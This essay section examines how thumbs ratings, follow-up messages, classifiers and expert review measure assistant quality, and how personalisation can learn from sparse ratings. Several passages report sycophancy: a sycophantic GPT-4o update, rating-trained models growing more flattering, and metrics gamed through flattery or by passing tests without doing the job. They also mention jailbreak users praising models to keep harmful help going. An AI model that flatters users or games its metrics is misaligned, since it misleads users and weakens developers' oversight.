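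The grading program was also noisy. It sometimes marked two answers differently for no apparent reason, or only because one added a phrase such as "but you know best" to the same advice. The researchers' examples of the preference model choosing the "worse" answer therefore need careful reading. In one, the parent of a three-year-old who is screaming because the television has gone off asks whether to give in. Both answers advise holding firm and suggest what to say to the child. The preference model gave 1.25 to the first, which gives brisk instructions, and 0.56 to the second, which adds that the parent knows the child best. The grading program marked the first as supporting a distortion, but many parents dealing with a tantrum would also prefer it, with good reason.

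### Tone as part of the service

The tantrum example supports a serious reply to this research, which is that tone is part of what an assistant provides. The parent could read and follow the brisk answer in seconds. Someone just given a diagnosis may take in more from a kind explanation than from a curt one, and clear headings help a reader find the step they need. A thumbs-up given for any of these reasons reflects a real benefit. If researchers treat every effect of style as a bias and subtract it, they will push developers towards answers that are correct but hard to use.

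Even a confident tone can serve the user if it shows which answers are more likely to be right. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers in a firm tone, of which 90 are right, and 100 in a hesitant tone, of which 60 are right. A sensible user checks the hesitant ones, finds the 40 mistakes, and is left with 10. If the developer then trains the assistant to always sound firm, because firm answers get better ratings, the user has no cue to check and is left with all 50 mistakes, even though the answers are as accurate as before.

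The reply is therefore strongest for qualities that would still please the user if they knew how good the answer was. Clear layout and kindness in delivering bad news meet this condition. Confidence meets it only when the assistant has grounds for it, and agreement only when the user is right. A year later, the café owner would probably still welcome the review's friendly opening, but not its praise for a lunch forecast that no café on that street could meet.

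### A test for the difference

A team can measure how much tone affects ratings by varying tone and correctness separately. It starts with questions that have checkable answers and writes two answers to each, one correct and one with a realistic mistake. It then rewrites both in a plain tone and in a pleasing one, which is warmer, more confident and better formatted. Each user sees only one of the four versions, chosen at random.

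Experts score the correctness of each version without knowing how users rated it. Two versions that differ only in tone should get the same score. If they don't, either the rewrite changed the content, as in Hosking and colleagues' cautious texts, or the tone swayed the experts too. The team can guard against the influence of tone by giving the experts a bare list of each answer's claims instead of the answer itself.

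Users rate the answer after reading it. Later, when they have tried it or learned whether it was right, the team asks them to rate it again, as Liang and colleagues did with their shoppers. Suppose 400 people see each version, with these results.

| | Positive share after reading | Positive share after learning the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 70% | 78% |
| Correct, pleasing | 82% | 84% |
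| Mistaken, plain | 62% | 30% |
| Mistaken, pleasing | 78% | 24% |

When people rate an answer right after reading it, a pleasing tone adds 14 points on average and correctness adds only 6, each with a margin of error of about 4 points. A team that used these ratings to decide what to launch would choose the pleasing answer with the mistake over the plain correct one, by 78% to 70%. Once people know the outcome, correctness adds 54 points. The pleasing tone still adds 6 points to the correct answer, which is a fair estimate of how much it helps, but it takes 6 points off the mistaken one, perhaps because people resent having been reassured.

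Deliberately giving people wrong answers is acceptable only in a study they have agreed to join, with low stakes and an explanation at the end. On a live product, the team can instead have experts score a random sample of answers that users have already rated. If users gave a thumbs-up to 75% of the wrong answers that sounded certain and 50% of the wrong answers that admitted doubt, the certain tone is probably raising ratings beyond what the content deserves. This comparison covers only the answers people chose to rate. The team should also compare answers to similar questions, because an assistant may sound certain mainly on easier ones. Finally, it should ask a few users to rate their answers again after acting on them, including some whose answers were right, so that the request doesn't reveal a mistake.

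## Checking ratings against other signs of success

Experts can find mistakes that users miss, but users know what they meant by the question, what they had already tried, and often whether the answer worked. Developers can learn more of this by asking for a short comment as well as a rating, and by looking at what users do next.

### What a written reason adds

Suppose the café owner presses thumbs-down on a candid review of her plan. If she adds "too harsh", the developer learns that the review was unwelcome and may soften the wording but keep the content. If she adds "you counted Sundays, when we're closed", the developer can check the sums. Without a comment, the developer can't tell which complaint she had or what to change.

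Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much such comments help a model repair an answer. They started with 500 hard requests, mainly in programming, maths and logic, and answers from OpenAI's model o3. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then inserted four kinds of error, one at a time, to produce 2,000 faulty answers. In one example, it removed the condition from a database command for deleting inactive users, so the command deleted all users.

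Gemini 3 Flash also wrote three possible user comments about each error: one explaining the fix, one naming the problem, and one stating only that the answer was wrong. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, revised the answers with and without these comments. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model that had seen the correct fix, checked whether the error was gone.

| Comment the model received | Errors fixed, large model | Errors fixed, small model |
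|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The paper's headline result, that feedback resolves 9% to 32% more cases, is the gap in percentage points between the first and last rows. (Elsewhere the paper gives slightly different averages for the small model, which make its gain 35 points.) The comment that the answer is wrong, the closest equivalent to a thumbs-down, raised the share of cases resolved by about 3 points for the large model and 10 for the small one, roughly a third of the gain from an explained fix. The researchers tested this comment on only 400 answers per model, so the 3-point gain could be due to chance.

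These comments were always right, because the model that wrote them had planted the error. Real users can be wrong, or can want something that nobody else would. So the researchers also took 1,000 cases from the ShareLM collection in which users had complained about an answer or corrected it. A program first removed complaints that applied only to that user, such as someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan, which left only 47.9% of them. A developer who has only thumbs-downs can't separate mistakes from personal wishes this way.

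When given the user's complaint, the large model resolved 89% of the real cases, up from 70% without it, and the small model resolved 53%, up from 26%. These figures are less reliable than the ones for planted errors because a case counted as resolved if the revision did what the user had asked, whether or not the user was right. The automatic check also agreed poorly with a human check of 63 cases (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors).

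### Why AI judges missed the improvement

Developers who rely on AI judges could easily have missed these gains. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the large model's revisions of the planted errors, this time without showing it the fix. It preferred the revision made without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the one made with feedback in 27.2%, and rated the rest as ties.

Some of those verdicts may be fair, since both revisions often fixed the error and the one made without feedback may have improved something else. The researchers looked only at cases where the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem and the other hadn't. For the large model's revisions, the judge picked the right one in 54.6% of the planted cases and 34% of the real ones. Choosing at random between the two answers and a tie would be right a third of the time. The judge did better with the small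 model's revisions, at 80.9% and 54% respectively.

Part of the explanation is that a model tends to miss the same errors when judging as when writing. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it was right 87.7% of the time on errors that it could repair without help and 72.2% on errors that it could repair only with a comment. The judge also tended to reward changes in style, which were more common in revisions made without feedback, while feedback led to more changes in content, such as facts and logic. If a judge doesn't notice that the delete command is missing a condition, the two commands look similar and it may prefer the tidier answer.

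The paper's title goes further than these results. The judge could recognise the fixes once shown them, and it usually recognised the small model's fixes without help. But a team that uses an AI judge to test the value of user comments could discard those comments in the cases where they help most. Replacing the judge with people isn't easy either, since people in the researchers' small trial struggled to compare such long answers on so many subjects.

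### Feedback from chat logs

An earlier study by Liu, Zhang and Choi, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had less success with users' complaints. The researchers collected conversations in which a user's next message showed dissatisfaction with an answer. They then had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write a new answer, giving it either the original request alone or the request and the complaint. They trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the new answers and tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench, which has longer, more complex requests from real users. GPT-4 scored the results, and higher scores are better on both tests.

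| Source of the chats, and model trained | MT-Bench, complaint hidden | MT-Bench, complaint shown | WildBench, complaint hidden | WildBench, complaint shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Showing the complaint helped in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons and made no difference in the fourth. It hurt in every WildBench comparison, and Vicuna's score there fell below the 26.0 it had before any training.

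Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that flawed evaluation explains such disappointing results. Another test in the earlier study, in which a reward model compared the new answers directly, fits that explanation. Answers written with the complaint won only 19% of the time when the reward model was given just the original request, and 48% when it was also given the complaint. A judge that misses fixes on hard questions might also explain part of the fall on WildBench, but GPT-4's scores on MT-Bench did show a benefit from the complaints, and Mistral's 20-point fall is large.

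The training method offers a simpler explanation. The models learned to answer a user's first request as though the user had already made the second. If someone asks for pasta and later says they are vegan, the model learns to give vegan recipes to people who ask for pasta. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes may make a model follow clear instructions less closely, and most of WildBench's requests are clear. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed personal complaints like the vegan's and used feedback to repair the answer it was about, without training a model on it. The evidence that a complaint helps fix its own answer is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves answers to other people's questions.

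### Reading the next message

Both studies relied on implicit feedback, which developers can collect even from people who never rate an answer. *BoRP* (2026) gives typical rules for scoring a user's acceptance of an answer. Strong praise earns 5. A logical follow-up question or a string of similar tasks earns 4, because the user has accepted the answer and is building on it. An unrelated new question earns a neutral 3, and corrections and repeated questions score lower.

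Such rules leave room for disagreement. Microsoft's researchers found that users of its Copilot assistant often changed the subject after a mistake, so the assistant could have failed even where the score was a neutral 3. A correction can also be part of ordinary work, such as revising a letter over five drafts. Liu and colleagues count rephrasing and requests for clarification as negative feedback, and by that standard they found feedback in about nine in ten of the WildChat follow-up messages they labelled by hand. *WildFeedback*, which used a different definition, found satisfaction or dissatisfaction in a far smaller share of the conversations in the same collection.

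Programs also miss much of the feedback that people find. Two of the researchers labelled the same conversations and agreed well on which messages contained feedback (kappa = 0.70). When GPT-4o-mini labelled every message in the full conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback.

Praise can mislead even when a program detects it correctly. In LMSYS, a collection of chats from Chatbot Arena, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get around a model's safety rules. The users praised the model to encourage it to keep helping with something harmful.

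### OpenAI's classifier compared with thumbs

The good-to-bad ratios for ChatGPT given earlier came from Chatterji and colleagues' Interaction Quality classifier, which used GPT-5 to label interactions Good, Bad or Unknown. Each label was based on a user's message, up to ten messages before it and the two after it. Good interactions were about three times as common as Bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025.

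The study's appendix describes two checks on the classifier. The first, on 149 messages from WildChat, produced the poor agreement mentioned earlier. Kappa was 0.14 (plausible range 0.01 to 0.27) between the classifier and the majority view of three people, and 0.20 among the people themselves. They saw the user's messages but not the assistant's answers, which the researchers thought were too long and technical for them to judge.

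The other check compared the classifier's labels with the about 60,000 ChatGPT thumbs described earlier. A Good label was 9.5 times as likely as a Bad one after a thumbs-up, but the two were about equally likely after a thumbs-down. The classifier therefore recognised satisfied users much better than dissatisfied ones.

A rough calculation shows that a Bad label is a poor guide to whether the thumb was up or down. Of every 100 thumbs, 86 are up. Leaving aside the Unknowns, those 86 split 9.5 to one, into about 78 Good and 8 Bad, while the 14 thumbs-downs split into 7 Good and 7 Bad. So about 8 of the 15 Bad labels follow a thumbs-up, and including the Unknowns would raise that share. The label matches the thumb 85 times in 100, but a program that called everything Good would match 86 times. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is about 0.39.

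A user's rating can reasonably conflict with their next message. They may like an answer and press thumbs-up, then find a flaw and complain. Comparing the two also leaves out everyone who stopped after the answer, including people who got what they needed and people who gave up.

### Microsoft's estimator

Microsoft used thumbs ratings to build SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User Satisfaction Rubrics), a method for estimating user satisfaction. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin et al., 2024) introduced the method, and Microsoft describes it in a post about its Copilot assistant. A language model reads conversations that users have rated and identifies signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the users' messages. It then condenses these signs into two lists of ten and scores new conversations against them.

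A developer can read the lists to see why a conversation scored badly, which a bare number wouldn't show. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) took the idea further with PRAISE, which develops its own written criteria for telling satisfied users from dissatisfied ones and then checks what users wrote against them.

On Copilot conversations with thumbs ratings, Microsoft's method had a weighted F1 score of 77.4, compared with 74.1 for asking GPT-4 whether the user was satisfied. F1 combines the share of a program's labels that are correct with the share of cases it finds, and the weighting counts the more common label more heavily. Microsoft's post doesn't give the share of thumbs-up in the test, so the score is hard to interpret. If 86% of the ratings were thumbs-up, as for ChatGPT, a program that always answered "satisfied" would score about 80.

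Microsoft then used SPUR to study a variety of tasks and found that people were more satisfied when they completed harder ones. But the satisfaction score and the completion measure both come from conversation logs, so a closing "thanks, that worked" could raise both even if the user later finds a mistake.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, tested a program modelled on SPUR against 6,474 answers that 90 people in China had rated from 1 to 5 in their own conversations. The program's scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with the users' ratings. It could answer only "satisfied" or "dissatisfied", which lowers the correlation, but it was also poor at finding dissatisfied users, with an F1 of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. A program that also used the person's earlier ratings had a correlation of 0.36, and a simple method that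 reused the person's past scores reached 0.33. Much of the information needed to predict a rating is therefore about the user and may not appear in a single conversation.

### Classifiers that inherit the bias of thumbs

A classifier checked only against thumbs can repeat their errors across many more conversations. A user delighted by a flattering review may press thumbs-up and write "this is brilliant, thank you". If the classifier then labels the conversation as satisfied, the developer has two signs of success that both come from the same flattery.

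The classifier may also work worse on people who never click. Suppose that 80% of dissatisfied users who click also complain in their next message, and that the classifier catches every complaint, so it finds 80% of failures when checked against thumbs. The developer then applies it to 1,000 answers given to people who never click. Of these answers, 300 failed, but users complained about only 20% of the failures, so the classifier finds 60. The developer assumes it found 80% of failures and so estimates 75 instead of the actual 300.

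Test data can hide this weakness. *CAUSE*, a study of satisfaction estimators for assistants that carry out specific tasks, reports that the standard test sets consist mostly of conversations with satisfied users. The researchers used language models to rewrite real conversations with different levels of satisfaction, which adds dissatisfied examples with little effort. However, invented complaints may be more explicit than real ones, and they can't represent users who leave without complaining.

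The best remedy is to check the classifier on randomly chosen answers, comparing its results with ratings requested from users, known outcomes or expert judgements. The developer should report separately how many failures the classifier finds among people who use the buttons and among people who don't.

### Signals with different faults

Two signals are better evidence than one if they go wrong for different reasons. Suppose that 75% of answers are good and that each of two signals is right 80% of the time, on good and bad answers alike. If one signal is positive, the chance that the answer is good is 92%. If both are positive and their errors are unrelated, it is 98%. But if both always go wrong on the same answers, perhaps because a pleasing tone makes both more likely to be positive, the chance stays at 92%. A classifier trained on thumbs is likely to share many of their errors, while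 a record of whether the code ran should share fewer.

Return visits show whether people find the product worth using, but people come back for many reasons. Chatterji and colleagues found that daily messages per weekly user rose within every group of people who had joined ChatGPT at around the same time. They attributed this to better models and to people discovering new uses. The measure covers only people who were active that week, so it could also rise if occasional users gave up and heavy users stayed. Someone may also return three times because the first two answers failed. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to a flattering assistant.

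Task outcomes, such as whether a script runs, depend less on the user's opinion than ratings do, but they are available only when someone can check the result. They can also miss mistakes, since a script can run and still give the wrong average. Experts can find such mistakes, but they may not know what the user wanted, and their judgement helps only if the company acts on it. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update after giving favourable user signals more weight than its expert testers' doubts.

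Conversations where ratings conflict with other signs of success are good ones to read first. A user may give a thumbs-up to code that never ran because the explanation was persuasive, or a thumbs-down to a correct answer because it was blunt.

| Signal | What it catches | What it misses | How it can be gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs | Immediate reactions and, with a written reason, the particular fault | Silent users, and faults the user hasn't noticed | Flattery, a warm closing line, or asking only at happy moments |
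| Next message | Thanks, corrections and repeated questions from people who never click | People who leave, and people too polite to complain | Ending each answer with an offer that invites another message |
| Return visits | Products that people abandon | Whether the answers were right, and whether users had any alternative | Reminders, flattery, or spreading one job over several visits |
| Task outcome | Code that crashes, bookings that fail and support cases that reopen | Jobs without a checkable result, and damage that appears later | Passing the test without doing the job, or counting only easy tasks |
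| Expert review | Errors and omissions that the user couldn't spot | What the user needed, and rare failures outside the sample | A confident tone, or choosing which answers the experts see |

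## Learning one person's preferences from a few ratings

Most of the checks described so far use ratings from many people, so individual errors partly cancel. An assistant that adapts to one person can learn only from that person's ratings, which are usually very few. Someone who sends 2,000 messages a year and rates 2% of the answers leaves 40 ratings. Even 2% is a high estimate, since Cider Chat's users rated only 0.6% of turns, which would give 12 ratings a year. ChatGPT's estimated rate of 0.1% would give two.

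### Forty ratings a year

Suppose this user likes short answers 70% of the time and long ones 50% of the time. The number of ratings of each style that a developer needs to show the difference is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two percentages. The 7.85 reflects the usual standard of proof, a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting one that is. The answer is about 90 ratings of each style. If 11% of her ratings flip, as the model described earlier implies for someone who repeats 80% of them, it is about 155.

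| How often she likes each style | Ratings of each, no flips | Years at 40 a year | Ratings of each, 11% flips | Years at 40 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 50% | 36 | 1.8 | 65 | 3.3 |
| 70% and 50% | 90 | 4.5 | 155 | 7.8 |
| 60% and 50% | 385 | 19 | 645 | 32 |

Researchers often work with more than a few ratings per person. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), a study of adapting to new users, tried to reproduce a shortage of feedback but still kept 50 comparisons for each new user in one dataset and 100 or 150 for each familiar one.

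An assistant can make a sensible guess with less evidence than this. If it adopts whichever style has the better record after 20 ratings of each, it will pick the right one about 90% of the time, or 84% with flips. A wrong guess does little harm if the assistant can reverse it later. Side-by-side choices need fewer clicks. If she picks the shorter answer 70% of the time, about 47 choices are enough to distinguish that from chance.

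Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* that the same person can want different styles in different situations. If our user's questions fall equally into five topics and her taste differs by topic, each style gets only four ratings per topic in a year. The chance of picking the right style for a topic then falls to about 71%.

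### How far people differ

Personalization is worth the trouble only if people want different things. The best evidence on this comes from PRISM, mentioned earlier. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models about subjects of their choice and scored the answers on a 1 to 100 scale whose numbers they couldn't see. Participants gave about 46 scores each, close to our user's total for a year.

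No model suited most people. In the US sample, the most popular model had at most a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% if people had chosen at random. Rankings also varied by region, with one model dropping seven places among participants in Asia and another rising seven places in Africa.

Some of this variation arises because participants wrote their own questions. But preferences still differed within one group of 14 people, half of them religious, who had asked nearly the same question, whether God exists. Participants didn't score the same answers twice, so the data can't show how much of the disagreement comes from individuals rating inconsistently.

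People agreed more about the basics. On average, they rated the importance of a model being factual, fluent and helpful at 86 to 89 out of 100. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their values at 54 on average, and those ratings varied widely. Length, formatting, refusals and similar features explained only 6% of the variation in how people scored responses, so a few style settings would probably miss most of what people were reacting to.

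### Starting from the average user

Because people have so many preferences in common, a developer can start by assuming that a new user's preferences are average, then gradually adjust that estimate as she rates responses. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each person's estimate toward the average.

Say that users like a certain style 80% of the time on average. The developer can write this as a Beta(8, 2) prior, which works as though every new user had already given eight thumbs-up and two thumbs-down. If our user then gives the style one thumbs-up and three thumbs-down, her raw share is 25%, but the shrunken estimate is

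(8 + 1) / (10 + 4) = 64%

This estimate is a weighted average, with a weight of 10 on the population's 80% and 4 on her own 25%. After 40 ratings in the same proportions, it would be 36%. Her own ratings count for more as they accumulate, but four are too few to conclude that she hates the style.

The number of imaginary ratings reflects an assumption about how much people differ. Beta(8, 2) implies that about nine users in ten like the style between 55% and 95% of the time. If tastes vary more than that, the developer should use fewer imaginary ratings so that each person's own ratings outweigh them sooner. A developer can estimate how much tastes vary from users who rate often, although those users may not resemble the rest.

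Shrinkage doesn't correct for clicking habits. Someone who clicks only when annoyed leaves only thumbs-down ratings, so the estimate will fall however well the assistant serves her. Comparing her ratings of two styles is safer than treating either figure as a measure of her satisfaction, since the same habit affects both.

### Borrowing from similar users

The average user is a crude starting point if some earlier users have tastes much closer to the newcomer's. For example, a system might have long records for two people, one who picks the shorter of two answers 90% of the time and one who picks it 30% of the time. A new user picks the shorter answer twice. The system starts by giving the two earlier users equal weight, then multiplies each weight by the chance that the person would have made the same two choices, which is 0.81 for the first and 0.09 for the second. The first person then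 has 90% of the total weight, so the system predicts that the newcomer will pick the shorter answer next time with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 84%.

*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) applies this idea to screen designs. After a few introductory questions, it describes a new user as a mixture of earlier ones. The method assumes that the records already include someone like the new user, and that people who agree about one thing will agree about the next.

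*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) tested borrowing from other users' ratings, with simulated users. Each user's preferences were a random mixture of ten reward models that often disagreed about which of eight good answers was best. The 1,000 new users had each judged answers to five questions, which might be unrelated to what they asked next. The system could also draw on ratings from 10,000 earlier users, who had each judged answers to 50 questions.

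To find people similar to a newcomer, the system converted answers into lists of numbers and calculated the average direction from each person's least favourite answers to their favourites. It picked the 20 earlier users whose directions were closest to the newcomer's and took three of their favourite answers, chosen for their similarity to the new question. Showing these to a small language model as examples worked slightly better than using the newcomer's own five examples.

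Even when a model does better with examples than without, the gain may have little to do with the user's taste. In a related experiment, the researchers showed the small model a user's least favourite answers labelled as favourites. It still did better than without examples, probably because stronger models had written all the answers. Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their simulated users closely resemble people, and they present the benchmark as a tool for developing methods.

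A simpler way to borrow from other users' data is to sort people into a few types. The survey *Personalization of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an effective option for people with little data, though less precise than learning from each individual.

### A compact model of each user

Borrowing can also be part of training. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) start from a flaw in ordinary preference training, which ignores who made each choice. They prove that the resulting model predicts the average preference for every user. If 80% of users always prefer candid feedback and 20% always prefer a gentler version, the model predicts that anyone will choose the candid one 80% of the time. This prediction is off by 20 percentage points for the majority and 80 for the minority, and the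 minority's error grows as the majority does.

Their method, P-RLHF, trains the language model together with a short numerical code for each user, which the model receives as a few extra "words" before the question. In one version, the code has a common part and a personal offset:

*e*ᵤ = *e*₀ + *o*ᵤ

Here *e*₀ represents what users share and *o*ᵤ represents how user *u* differs from that. Another version makes each code a personal mixture of a few typical ones, which needs much less data per person. During training, the model learns to predict each choice both with the user's own code and with *e*₀ alone. Someone who has never rated anything gets *e*₀, so the method treats them as an average user.

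For the first test, the researchers took the ten people who had labelled the most pairs of summaries in a public dataset and replaced their real choices so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the other three. Li and colleagues count this as the right result, because an empty answer is the shortest possible one, and it shows that the model had learned a rule it had not been told. It also shows how literally a system can apply a preference, since no real person who likes brevity wants an empty summary.

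In another test, GPT-4 simulated six users with opposing tastes, such as for friendly or unfriendly answers. It chose the personalized answers about 90% of the time over those of two models without personalization, and 70% of the time over those of an ordinary model given a written description of the user's taste.

The last test used the real PRISM ratings for training, but GPT-4o again judged the answers in place of the users. The personalized versions won 62% to 66% of comparisons with a model trained in the ordinary way. Those percentages overstate the advantage, because a tie counted as a win for both sides. If two models were equally good and a fifth of the comparisons were ties, each would score 60%. The comparison also covered only 76 answers for 20 people, though a variant did about as well with 70 people.

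The simulated users in *PRISM-X*, described earlier, give more reason to doubt that GPT-4o can stand in for particular people. Even when Kirk and colleagues showed it a person's profile and real conversations with four models, it picked that person's favourite model in only 40% of trials. Chance would give 25%, and people's own scores matched their rankings 69% of the time.

### Choosing the next question

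All of these methods use whatever ratings a user happens to give. An assistant could learn faster by choosing which two answers to ask the user to compare. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) presents a method for this called AMPLe. AMPLe represents a user's taste as a set of weights that add up to one, for instance 0.2 on harmlessness, 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.1 on humour. Automatic scorers rate every answer on each quality, and the weighted sum of those scores represents how much the user likes the answer.

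At the start, every set of weights is equally plausible. The system then looks for a pair of answers where half of the plausible users would choose one and half the other. Whichever answer the user picks, half of the possibilities become less likely. A good player uses the same method to guess a number between 1 and 1,000. If the user never made a mistake, ten questions could in principle separate about 1,000 kinds of user.

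People make mistakes, so AMPLe never rules out any weights completely. With a tolerance of 0.1, it multiplies the plausibility of weights that fit her choice by 0.9 and of weights that don't by 0.1. One wrong click makes her true weights nine times less plausible relative to weights that fit the click, and one later correct choice that distinguishes between them reverses this. Without any tolerance, a single wrong click would eliminate her true weights for good.

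Oh and colleagues tested AMPLe on simulated users who made more errors when two answers were close. These users chose wrongly about 10% of the time in one task and 20% in another. AMPLe came closer to the true weights than the three other methods at every noise level tested. In one run, the user's second choice was wrong, and the estimate began to recover after the third. With four qualities to weigh, AMPLe needed about 20 choices from a user who never made errors and about 40 from one who did.

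Forty choices equal a full year of our user's ratings, and each requires her to read two answers. That might work as a short questionnaire at sign-up, but few people would put up with it in daily use. The questions get harder as the system learns, because the pair of answers that best divides the remaining possibilities is one she likes almost equally. AMPLe also assumes that the developer has listed the right qualities in advance and that the weight she gives each one never changes, though the researchers acknowledge that real preferences can shift with the situation.

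### Letting users say what they want

A user can write one sentence, such as "keep answers under 200 words unless I ask for more," to tell the assistant what might otherwise take 180 ratings, and possibly years, to establish. This works only if she knows what she wants and can describe it, and if the model follows the instruction.

PRISM's participants each wrote a few sentences on how an AI model should behave. When Kirk and colleagues showed 530 of them their statements two years later, 92% agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences. Slightly under half edited them, mostly in small ways. Most of the 530 had started using AI much more often in between, so this is good evidence that stated preferences last.

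But stated preferences may not predict ratings well. In the original study, participants said in advance which qualities mattered to them, and after each conversation they said why they had chosen their favourite model. The two sets of answers were only weakly related. This may be partly because the questions differed. People might also mean what they say and still react differently in the moment. The café owner could sincerely ask for blunt criticism and press thumbs-down when she gets it. Her request would then probably be the better guide to what would serve her.

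*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models, found that user profiles contain useful information but that models have trouble using it reliably. Model size alone didn't determine performance.

### A test with real people

*PRISM-X* is the most direct test of these methods so far, because the people who supplied the ratings also judged the results. Kirk and colleagues used the P-RLHF method to train a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on PRISM's ratings. In September 2025, participants talked to four versions without knowing which was which. One had learned each person's preferences, and another had trained on everyone's pooled ratings. A third received a prompt with the person's demographic details and, in half the cases, a GPT-4o summary of their past conversations and preferences. The fourth was the original model.

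| Version | Chosen as best after one answer | Rating compared with the original, out of 100 | Extra a week that people would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the person's own ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Prompt about the person | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |
| Original | 22.0% | | |

Most of the improvement came from training on everyone's pooled ratings. Learning the individual's preferences added only 1.5 points out of 100, and when people ranked the models after a full conversation, the difference between the individual and pooled versions could easily have been chance. A small gain is roughly what one would expect from 46 ratings per person, although PRISM's detailed scores hold more information than thumbs. Kirk and colleagues suggest another reason for the small gain. People ask about different things, so a model trained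 on everyone's ratings may already adapt to each person through the kind of question they ask.

Prompts that describe a user to the model may work better in other settings than they did here. The researchers used small models and didn't refine the wording, and they expect prompts to do better with leading models. The prompted versions also wrote the shortest answers, and each extra 100 characters in an opening answer multiplied the odds that people would choose it by about 1.6. After the researchers adjusted for length, the prompts no longer did significantly worse in the rankings. The individually trained model kept an advantage over the original after the same adjustment.

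Training on ratings also made the models more sycophantic and more likely to act like a friend. On ten-point scales scored by an AI model, the two trained versions rose by half a point on the first trait and 0.6 points on the second. Participants favored both traits, even among answers of similar length, but they favored specific, tailored content about twice as strongly as flattery. Part of the individual version's small lead may therefore come from answers that suited the person better, but nobody asked participants later whether the advice had been good.

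People also cared about how a system gets its information. They rated methods that learn from their stated preferences and their judgements at 74 out of 100 for acceptability, and methods that infer things from their history, demographics or psychology at 53.

### Reading too much into a few clicks

With so little data, a system can easily draw the wrong lesson from a correct record of clicks. Suppose our user is irritable one evening and marks down five detailed answers in an hour. Starting from the Beta(8, 2) prior, the system lowers its estimate of how often she likes detailed answers from 80% to 53%. Because the same mood caused all five ratings, they carry little more information than one. If the system counted them as a single thumbs-down, the estimate would be 73%. This kind of adjustment also matters for AMPLe, because its simulated users made their mistakes independently.

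Reducing the weight of old ratings over time is another protection, but it limits how much evidence can accumulate. If each rating loses half its weight every six months, a user who gives 40 a year will never have more than about 29 ratings' worth of evidence, however long she stays. Stated preferences changed little in two years, so a slower reduction seems reasonable for lasting tastes.

A system can also mistake a dislike of an answer's content for a dislike of its tone. Suppose the café owner likes 30% of answers with bad news and 80% of those with good news, whatever their tone, and the assistant delivers most of its bad news bluntly.

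| | Blunt answers | Gentle answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news | 8 answers, 30% liked | 2 answers, 30% liked |
| Good news | 2 answers, 80% liked | 8 answers, 80% liked |
| All answers | 40% liked | 70% liked |

Her ratings suggest that she strongly prefers gentle answers, but she has no such preference. A worse system might conclude that she likes gentle answers because they leave out the criticism, and stop telling her about the lunch figure. More ratings of the same kind would only make the system more certain. To find out whether she is reacting to the tone or the news, it has to vary the tone while keeping the news the same, as in the test of tone described earlier.

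The methods that make small samples usable work worst for people with unusual tastes. A blind user whose software reads answers aloud may find tables nearly useless and like only 10% of the answers that contain them, while other users like 80%. With the same prior, the estimate for him is still 45% after ten ratings and 24% after 40. Borrowing from similar users helps him only if the records include people like him, and a model built from a few typical users may include none who resemble him. A written instruction to avoid tables would serve him far better than any number of ratings.

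The average result for a population can improve while some groups do worse. In the 2024 PRISM study, Kirk and colleagues simulated letting different groups choose one model for everyone. The population as a whole did slightly better when 100 white Americans chose than when a representative sample of 100 Americans did, but people who weren't white did worse.

### Testing a personal model

A developer can't prove from 40 ratings that the system has understood one user, but it can test whether the method works across many users. It hides the last ten ratings of each of 1,000 users, trains on the rest, and checks how well the personal models predict the 10,000 hidden ratings. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) compares each user's model with one fitted to the whole population and one fitted to a different, randomly chosen user. If the personal model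 predicts no better than the other user's model, it has learned nothing about the person. If it predicts better than the other user's model but not the population model, the developer would do better to use the population model for everyone.

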